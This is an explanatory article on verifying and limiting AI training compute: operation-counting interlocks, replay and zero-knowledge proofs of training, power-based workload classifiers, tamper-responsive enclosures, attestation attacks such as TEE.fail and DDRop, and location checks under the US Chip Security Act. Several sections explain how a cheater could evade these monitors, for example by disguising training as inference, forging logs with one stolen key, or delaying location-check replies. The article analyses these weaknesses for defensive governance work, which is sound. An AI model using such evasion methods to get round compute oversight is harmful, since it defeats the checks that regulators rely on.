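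Real interlocks make this slightly harder because they start sending data before all of it is ready. An accelerator might announce 5,000 operations and then perform another 150 that affect the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to announce more than the current count, say 5,200, and stop the message if the count goes above that before the end. The interlock also holds back incoming data until the message is complete. The equation then becomes

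*D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) ≤ *L*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) ≤ *D*<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) + 200

The error does not build up, because each new announcement replaces the old number instead of adding to it.

### What the count takes on trust

The proof assumes that each interlock has an accurate count of its own accelerator's operations. The interlock could read the chip's performance counters, examine the instructions the chip receives, or estimate the count from power use. If the local counter misses half the operations, every logged total that includes its count will be too low, even though the proof is still valid. An attacker with physical access might also reset the counter. If the owner switches a chip off and restores power too soon, the chip's memory may still hold a nearly finished model when the count restarts at zero.

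Data from outside the system is a bigger problem, because a file of "training data" could contain the weights of a half-trained model. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock log a hash of each outside file. An auditor could later inspect the file with that hash and attest that people produced its contents. This check is harder when developers train on text written by other models, because the log leaves out the computation used to produce that text.

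Alternatively, the device can impose a delay by accepting an outside file only if the file's hash appeared in a public record long enough ago. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the delay is three months. A developer who wants to train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations then needs ten runs, each starting from the weights saved by the last. The nine gaps between runs add 27 months to the training time. Petrie and Aarne instead count ten delays, for a total of at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds may be enough against a developer who runs the parts in parallel, because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly.

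The log also leaves out work whose results are never sent. Petrie and Aarne mention this only in a footnote, citing failed attempts to generate reasoning examples, but it could become a large loophole. Suppose 1,000 accelerators each spend 10<sup>18</sup> operations on the same hard problem, and only the one that solves it sends its solution to the model in training. The receiving log goes up by 10<sup>18</sup>, although the search took 10<sup>21</sup>. The invariant still holds because it covers only accelerators that sent something. A stricter rule could count the work of every accelerator on the declared network toward a model's total, whether or not it sent anything, but this would overcount whenever some of them were doing unrelated work.

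### Declared operations and random checks

The guarantee processor could require the owner to declare every operation and then check the declarations, instead of relying on a counter. Each declaration would name a mathematical operation, the blocks of memory it uses and the block it changes. Together with the transfers between chips, the declarations form a compute graph, a record of how each piece of data was produced. Petrie and Aarne estimate that recording the graph would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or 78 gigabytes over 90 days. That is manageable, but storing the whole cluster's graph on every device is not, because with 100,000 accelerators it would grow by a gigabyte a second. The devices would have to analyze the graph together.

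To check a declaration, the guarantee processor recomputes a randomly chosen part of the result. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about two trillion operations, but recomputing one entry of the product takes only about 20,000. If the owner has falsified a fraction *f* of the results, a single random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*. The probability that *n* independent checks catch it is therefore

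1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of the operations falsified, 500 checks catch the fraud with a probability of 99.3%, however many operations there are in total.

This works only if the checker sees authentic data. Petrie and Aarne would let the guarantee processor read the accelerator's memory directly, but they warn that a skilled attacker might fake what it reads. All 500 checks could then pass even if every result were false. The owner also must not know in advance which parts the checker will choose. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) have the trainer first commit to hashes of the model's intermediate states. The sample is then drawn using a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

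The formula also gives much weaker assurance if the cheating is concentrated in one place. Suppose an owner records a small, legal training run in 10,000 segments, but in one of them replaces the weights with those of a much larger secret run. Only 0.01% of the segments are false, so 500 random checks have about a 5% chance of finding the false one. Such a jump should change the weights far more than ordinary training does, so an auditor can look for it by also replaying the segments with the largest changes, as an earlier scheme called Proof-of-Learning does. The owner could spread the jump over many segments to make each change look normal, but random checks would then be much more likely to find one of them.

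### Experiments with replayed training

Nguyen and colleagues tested their scheme on 2,700 runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, comparing two ways of finding false records. Statistics about each training step exposed strong tampering, but no statistical test could distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics. Replaying random segments caught the invented runs about as often as the formula predicts. The complete system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, which would be far too many for a treaty.

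Replay is difficult because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and accelerators do not always add in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues therefore accept small differences, which a cheater could exploit. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) instead force the chip to calculate the same way every time. They replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. At 7 billion parameters, their method made training 13% to 50% slower.

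Xia and colleagues also planted three false records in a run of 100 steps and drew ten steps at random to check. The checker accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which was falsely recorded as leaving the weights unchanged. They then tried to reduce the work by checking suspicious-looking steps more often. This cut audit time by 49% or 67% when the cheating consisted of altered learning rates, but audits took 38% longer when it consisted of skipped updates, which did not look suspicious.

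Their exact replay needs the same type of chip and the same software, but a guarantee processor is a different type of chip from the accelerator. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a complete training run that avoids this restriction. Anyone can repeat any step and get identical results on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs or Apple chips, but the central matrix operations were several times slower than usual. Making the checker match the accelerator's rounding might avoid most of that slowdown. Xia and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a system that exactly reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

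*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) comes closest to flexHEG's division of labor. A trusted processor recomputes a random sample of the steps an untrusted GPU performs, stops the training if the results differ too much, and signs a certificate at the end.

Most of this work is meant to show a customer that a provider has done all the training the customer paid for. Under a treaty, a rival state would instead want to know that a developer has not done too much. Replaying every step from random starting weights to the finished model would show that the declared operations are enough to produce it, but not that the chips did nothing else. Xia and colleagues note that passing their audit does not establish how much computation the provider used. To rule out extra work, the guarantee processor would also have to check that memory changes only through declared operations.

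A failed check can also result from faulty hardware rather than cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that modest sampling deters providers from cheating because a single detection destroys trust in them. For example, checking 1% of 1,000 blocks catches a provider who altered 100 of them about 65% of the time. But a state accused over one wrong result could blame a faulty chip, perhaps correctly. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed most of the unexpected ones to hardware.

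### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs, such as the weights. Unlike formal verification, it covers only one run. A rival does not need to trust the owner's chips, because the evidence is mathematical. Checking the proof usually takes less than a second.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, especially for training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from each step to the next. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, for a network thousands of times smaller than a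 leading language model.

Researchers have reduced the computation these proofs require by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only training that changes a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Liang and colleagues have the owner prove the finished model's performance instead of its training. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the owner proves how well the model predicts them.

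| System | What the evidence covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds to prove |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One training step of a small adapter | 17 to 31 seconds to prove |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds to prove, once |
| Xia and colleagues (replay) | Sampled adapter training steps, 7 billion parameters | Training 13% to 50% slower, plus about 3.6 seconds per replayed step |

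The times come from different models and hardware, so they are only roughly comparable. Replay takes much less computation overall because the auditor checks only a sample, but the auditor has to see the weights and the data. This access would matter less with flexHEG, where the auditor would be a processor inside the owner's own sealed box. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that zero-knowledge proofs still reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because it is part of the statement the owner proves.

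### From a count to a policy claim

Even a correct count doesn't show what the operations were for. A treaty might restrict training but not inference, or have special rules for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap sets aside at least 14 person-years for automatic rule checks, of which four are for basic questions such as the number of operations and the rest are for harder ones like these.

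Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how well anyone can check, before a program runs, that it won't train a model. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property concerning what it computes, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, a program might search for the solution to an equation and begin training only if it finds one. To know whether that program ever trains a model, an inspector has to know whether a solution exists.

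A regulator could approve only programs with a fixed list of operations, which are easy to analyze. This would exclude many modern models, including mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determines which parts of the network run. Logging each operation as it happens works for these models too, because the program has already taken one branch or the other and the checker only has to examine a finite list of what the chip did. But the checker can detect a violation only after it has begun.

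Someone still has to define training in terms of that list. Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors, and this leaves a recognizable pattern of operations. Evolution strategies instead try random changes to the weights and move toward those that work best, which takes only the operations of ordinary inference and some simple arithmetic. A broader definition, such as any change to the weights, would cover these methods but miss a system that improves by writing notes for its own later use. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which look like inference, so the count depends heavily on whether the definition includes them.

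### Classifiers can only be tested

Some researchers teach a classifier to recognize training from examples instead of defining it. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of kinds it had not seen before. These results apply only if the GPU owner cannot forge the readings. Preventing forgery would require tamper-proof counters, signed reports and attestation of the monitoring software.

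An auditor can avoid relying on the chip's own readings by measuring its power supply from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 1,610 five-second recordings. On undisguised work, their classifier told training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. For three of the four, a classifier trained on the other disguises caught the disguised training at least 99% of the time.

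The fourth disguise hid brief adapter updates among long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule based on the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this particular disguise, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch others. They also used only one GPU.

Formal verification could show that such a monitor's firmware reads the right counter, runs the agreed classifier and signs the classifier's actual output. It cannot show that the classifier's answers are right, because nobody has a precise specification of what training looks like in a power reading. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time would mislabel about 1,000 chips in a data center with 100,000.

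Petrie and Aarne point out that a cheater who knows the classifier can adjust the workload until it passes. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but then a rival state could not check the code used to classify workloads in its data centers. They also suggest running improved classifiers on old logs, which might reveal in two years a disguise that works today. This could deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, though not one that only needs to stay ahead until then.

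### What the number of operations measures

Regulators count training operations because the total is a rough guide to what a model can do. It is becoming less reliable because developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being useful for regulation as the two become more alike. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that limits on training computation are still useful for deciding which models to examine, but cannot be the whole regulatory system. An error of 10% hardly matters if the count only decides which models get a closer look, and regulators can set the threshold low enough to allow for it. But if a chip shuts down when the count reaches the limit, the same error could stop a lawful training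 run or let a forbidden one finish.

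## Sealed enclosures and attestation: where proof meets physics

A proof about an operation counter assumes that only the device's own circuits and firmware can change the count. The enclosure has to keep that assumption true, because someone who opens the device may be able to reset the counter directly, an attack that Petrie and Aarne list among those on flexHEG.

### Detecting a breach

The simplest protections are seals, locks and cameras, which show inspectors afterwards that someone opened a device. People have reportedly defeated some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without being noticed.

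A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a breach and responds on its own. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill damages the conductor. Other sensors measure radiation, laser light, supply voltage and temperature. Any sensor can trigger the response by itself, so an attacker can't prevent it by disabling a single part. A battery keeps the sensors running when someone unplugs the device. In the 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues, losing the battery also triggers the response.

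An accelerator may still work after losing its keys, so Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy it. Capacitors that charge during normal operation can send a damaging voltage through critical circuits. This method requires few changes to existing designs. Antifuses are tiny memory cells that a high voltage sets permanently. Designers could scatter millions of them through the accelerator so that its circuits work only while the cells are unset, but they would have to design the chip this way from the start. The most experimental option is nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy parts of the chip.

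The whole mechanism relies on two steps:

breach → alarm → accelerator disabled

Engineers can prove that the controller's logic carries out the second step, and that it does so within a deadline in milliseconds. The first step depends on drills, wires and temperatures, so they have to test it. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that detects intruding objects by their effect on radio waves inside the enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes.

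Self-destruction also creates a danger for the owner. If each device averages one false alarm every 1,000 years, a data center with 100,000 of them loses about 100 accelerators a year. A rival who learned how to trigger the alarm remotely could destroy them all. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody can trigger the response maliciously at scale. The part of this requirement that covers network messages is another good target for a proof.

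### A key made from the wall

An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery. Manufacturing always varies a little, so no two conductive meshes have exactly the same electrical properties. The device measures its own mesh and computes a secret key from the result, so the key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. This technique is called a physically unclonable function. If someone drills through the mesh, the device computes the wrong key and can no longer sign reports or decrypt its data.

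Computing the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors to catch someone who breaks in while the device is running. The readings drift as the device heats up, so the device must correct for this to get the same key each time. If it corrects for too much variation, it may also correct for the change caused by a very small hole.

Using the key to disable a damaged accelerator, for example by encrypting firmware it needs, has a further weakness. All accelerators of one type need the same firmware, so an attacker who gets one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, can use it on all of them.

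### Getting 1,200 watts out of a sealed box

The best enclosures on the market protect small cryptographic processors, which produce little heat, but Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues calculated that a copper wall two centimeters thick could carry 700 watts away from a chip of 820 square millimeters if the chip were 42 °C hotter than the outside. Carrying 1,200 watts from the same area would require a difference of 73 °C, or about half that for the B200, which spreads its heat over two large dies.

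Petrie and Aarne suggest several alternatives. Air could flow through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, while a radio sensor checks the foam's shape. Cooling liquid could enter through protected pipes, or circulate only inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall. A very thin enclosure could also fit between the chip and its cooler.

Larger enclosures are easier to design and cool, but chips break, and every repair is an opportunity to tamper. A sealed rack of 72 chips would be interrupted about every 26 days at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 chips. Many interruptions need no repair, and a rack could contain spare chips, but keeping it closed for years would be hard.

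### What a level 4 certificate is worth

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. At level 4, the highest, the protection must surround the whole device, detect break-in attempts from any direction, and erase the keys immediately when it detects one. Laboratories test this protection, but the standard doesn't require a formal proof that it works. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

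The certificate covers key protection, so it would not show that an accelerator stops working after a breach. Petrie and colleagues suggest a modified version for flexHEG. A harder problem is that manufacturers keep most details of these enclosures secret as part of the protection, whereas flexHEG's design is supposed to be public so that rivals can trust it.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but found the cost per device hard to estimate. The time needed per chip strongly affects how quickly a state could unlock a large number of them. Suppose a state has 50 teams and ruins one chip in five. Unlocking 10,000 chips would take 500 working days if each attempt takes a team two working days, but about three months of ordinary working weeks if each attempt takes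 two hours.

### Confidential computing as a test of attestation

Companies already sell remote attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. The processor isolates the customer's virtual machine from all other software, encrypts its memory, and signs a report of what software it loaded. Nvidia extended this to GPUs with the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how each GPU uses a unique key from the factory to derive the key that signs its reports. The H100 software studied in that paper did not support several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between GPUs as part of the protection on the newer Blackwell chips.

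Researchers have proved some of the theory behind attestation. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Rocq to compare two systems. In the real one, the verifier checks a report's signature with the device's public key. In the ideal one, the verifier consults a perfect record of everything the device has signed. A forged report would reveal the difference, because only the real verifier would accept it. If Adv measures how well an attacker can tell the real system from the ideal one, the theorem is that for every attacker *A*,

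Adv<sub>attestation</sub>(*A*) ≤ Adv<sub>signature</sub>(*A*′)

where *A*′ is the same attacker, using the attestation protocol to attack the signatures. Forging attestations is therefore at least as hard as forging signatures. Zain and colleagues could not prove in their framework that the signature routines themselves are secure, so this remains an assumption. The attacker in their model also never has the private key.

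Weerasena, Das and Mishra, one of whom works at AMD, analyzed SEV, AMD's version of confidential computing, in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026). They wrote a model of about 1,400 lines from the public specification and checked whether 23 properties hold when the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, is malicious. All 14 confidentiality properties and all seven integrity properties held, as did one of the two availability properties. The other failed because nothing forces the hypervisor to let a protected machine run, and AMD does not promise that it will. A data center owner could therefore freeze a monitoring program inside such a machine. The program could still provide evidence if the regulator treats a missing report as a warning, but it could not enforce a limit.

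The model leaves out the detailed circuits of the processor. It also assumes that the cloud provider set up the machine correctly.

### The attacker the vendors left out

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. The researchers forged an attestation report with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machines.

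In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another physical attack, DDRop. The processors can confirm that data in memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so a protected machine may keep using old data. On Intel's system, the researchers could also forge attestation reports. Weerasena and colleagues had checked that a malicious hypervisor cannot return a memory page to an earlier version, but their analysis did not cover an attacker who interferes with the memory hardware.

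Both attacks violated the assumption that nobody with access to the machine would tamper with its hardware. The vendors had never promised protection against such tampering. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain out of scope, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that the industry gave up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for very low overhead, so customers have to trust cloud companies to guard the machines.

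That arrangement is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data center, but in chip governance the data center's owner is the suspect. Research on AI verification often shares the vendors' assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of AI models, puts physical attacks and swapped GPUs out of scope. Nvidia also leaves data unencrypted in the memory inside the GPU package, because it considers opening the package highly impractical. A state that owns thousands of GPUs has enough to ruin many while it learns to open the package.

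Other failures required no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from an earlier generation of AMD's protected processors using only software. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a gap in a widely used way of combining attestation with encrypted connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a client can verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a different one. None of the seven countermeasures the researchers tested prevented this. Under a treaty, an inspector might similarly receive answers from a compliant chip in place of one that breaks the rules.

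A valid report also doesn't show who controls the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a report just like one from Google's data center. Intel has designed an endorsement in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would help Google's customers, but under a treaty the operator has a reason to lie, so the other side's inspectors would need to sign instead.

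### One opened chip or one stolen key

A state that wants to train a large model covertly needs thousands of working accelerators, so unlocking a handful gains it little. A stolen secret may be much more useful.

| What the attacker gets | What it makes possible | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator without its limit | A tiny amount of extra computation | Make each chip expensive to open |
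| One chip's signing key | False reports in that chip's name | A registry of chips, and checks for impossible reports |
| Model weights from one chip's memory | Copying whatever part of the model is there | Prevent even a single breach |
| A signing key that every chip trusts | False licenses or firmware for every chip | Keep the key out of the chips and require several signers |

With a registry, a regulator can reject reports that credit one chip with the work of ten. But a single extracted key can do more damage in a system where devices rely on each other's records. In the operation count from the previous section, each device sends a log of earlier work along with its data. A cheater who extracted one device's key could use it to sign a nearly empty log for a half-trained model. Uncompromised devices that had just restarted would accept the weights and count from almost zero. Two terabytes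 of weights would pass through a fast network link in about 20 seconds, and the cheater could repeat the process whenever the count got too high.

The proof about the log would still be valid, because it assumes every device follows the protocol. Designers could require several devices in separate enclosures to confirm the history of any large set of weights, so that one stolen key would not be enough to fake that history. This would make the protocol slower, but the delay seems worth accepting.

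### From a verified design to a manufactured chip

A factory could also add a back door before anyone seals the enclosure. Imaging a random sample of 300 chips catches this about 95% of the time if the factory altered 1% of the batch, but only if the inspectors recognize every alteration they see. If each image of an altered chip reveals it only half the time, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 78%

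and the inspectors need about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

Inspectors have to choose their imaging method carefully because some tampering leaves a chip's wiring as designed. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator this way by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

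Sampling is almost useless if one altered chip in a batch of a million is enough to steal a valuable key, because a sample of 300 would include that chip only 0.03% of the time. This is another reason to design the system so that no single chip matters much.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The factory doesn't know which part of the chip will check licenses or hold keys, so placing a useful back door is harder. Inspectors can also compare the regular structure of an FPGA more easily, and the buyer can choose among many configurations that do the same job. A proof about the circuit would apply to the configuration, but people would still have to trust the underlying chip and the process that loads the configuration.

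In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which include programmable logic (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, notes that the protection covers the back of the chip. A chip like this might serve as a guarantee processor, but it would not protect the accelerator next to it.

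Petrie and Aarne's other safeguard, a vote among processors from three manufacturers, makes secrets harder to protect. If all three processors hold the signing key, any of them can leak it. The designers could split the key so that two processors must cooperate on each signature. The circuit that compares the processors' answers would then be the weak point, but it could be small enough to prove correct and inspect thoroughly.

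### How far can proof reach?

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", such as GPUs that would check that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. They argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can make a false theorem true. AI would do much of the work of finding the proofs.

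Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols but only weak ones about the physical world, where every model is an approximation and nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. He also expected AI to arrive too late to help much with this. For software, AI has already made proofs far easier to produce, as the 123 verified libraries show. But none of those proofs models an attack on the hardware, so they do little to address his main objection.

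Engineers can build devices for which a simple model is accurate enough, so they do not have to model the whole world. A digital circuit treats a range of voltages as a 1, so small physical variations usually disappear before they affect the result. This is why proofs about programs normally hold on real computers. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023), Tan, Fisseha and colleagues used this approach to verify a small circuit that computes on encrypted data. They proved that no program can make it reveal that data through its digital signals or timing.

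The proof assumes that the attacker cannot measure the circuit's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or change anything inside it. Someone with physical access can push the device outside the conditions under which the proof's simple model is accurate. Sensors can detect some of these attempts, but then the guarantee depends on the sensors, which can be attacked in the same way.

Petrie and Aarne set a lower standard, under which a device is secure enough if cheating costs more than it is worth to most adversaries. This is more realistic for chip governance, but it relies on estimates of cost and motivation that no proof checker can examine. Dickson is therefore right that "provably compliant" promises too much for a device in the hands of a hostile state. A claim that engineers could actually prove has the form

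device intact → (enabled → *c* ≤ *L*)

where *c* is the computation since the last valid license and *L* is the limit. Here "intact" has to mean both that the factory built the verified design and that nobody has tampered with it since. Dickson expects guarantees about physical systems to require intensive, continuing inspection, and in this case the inspectors would have to keep checking that the device is intact for as long as the agreement lasts.

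## Export controls: location checks and the US Chip Security Act

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 restricted chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1.09 million. Many were newer than the H100, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

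The range is wide because much smuggling goes unnoticed. The cases in indictments and press investigations add up to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, and two of them make up most of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases could be from 10% to 80% of the total.

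Smuggling is easy partly because chips change hands so often. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced chips through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian ports. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has very few resources for tracing chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. US authorities have also secretly put trackers in suspicious shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These trackers can lead investigators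 to a warehouse, but a smuggler who finds one can throw it away.

### What the Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to keep checking where chips are after the sale. The bill covers high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length. The bill defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". It lists about four options, including regular audits at the buyer's site and location checks that time a signal's trip to the chip and back. Only one is required, and the Commerce Department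 decides which. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as available techniques make practicable. An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip.

The committee also gave the government and industry more time:

| Requirement | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
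| Rule for reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the ones it considers appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic mechanisms would be due in December 2027, and the stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman blames pressure from industry for the delays. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that could be in place within about a year, so the first deadline looks reasonable. Rehman's complaint about the audits is more serious. The Act describes them as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be unannounced, and a company that knows the date can borrow servers to fill its empty racks.

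Congress is considering the Act as part of the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for decades. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to that bill, including the Chip Security Act, and the Chinese government objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the final text could appear within days. Congress had not passed the bill by December 6, when Senator Jim Banks's office released remarks urging a vote without delay (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control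 law now*, 2026). The final text may differ from the committee's.

### From a delay to a distance

A GPS receiver in the server would be the obvious way to locate a chip, but the owner could place a small transmitter next to it and feed it false satellite signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* prefers to measure delays, which is less precise but much harder to fake. The check has four steps:

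1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key listed for that chip.
4. It calculates how far away the chip could be at most.

If the reply takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* satisfies

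*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

because the signal has to go there and back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the result is 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. A landmark in Singapore that gets such a reply can rule out China, since even the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away. Radio signals through air travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator would calculate with that speed and get 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

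The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can seem farther from Singapore than it is, but never closer. However, if the regulator estimates a position by treating the delays to several landmarks as exact distances, the owner can shift the estimate by adding delays. The random number must also be unpredictable. Otherwise, a smuggler could have the chip sign a year's worth of answers before it leaves Singapore, and an ordinary computer there could send them when asked.

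In practice, the formula gives a loose limit. Suppose a chip is 300 km from the landmark, but the cable between them is 500 km long, and the routers and the signing take another millisecond. The reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 600 km. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The landmark can repeat the challenge and use the fastest reply, which reduces the delay from congestion but not the delay from the cable's length.

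Hanoi is a harder case than Singapore because it is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 1.4 milliseconds, including the time taken to sign it. A regulator who subtracted a typical signing time could rule out more locations, but a smuggler who could sign faster than that could then use the time saved to hide extra distance.

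### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways to locate chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise's account in Tavenner, only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips are not secure enough, and some are also not accurate or verifiable enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the criteria.

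The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This result depends on how well the simulated smugglers resemble real ones. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, because a failed check only identifies where investigators should look.

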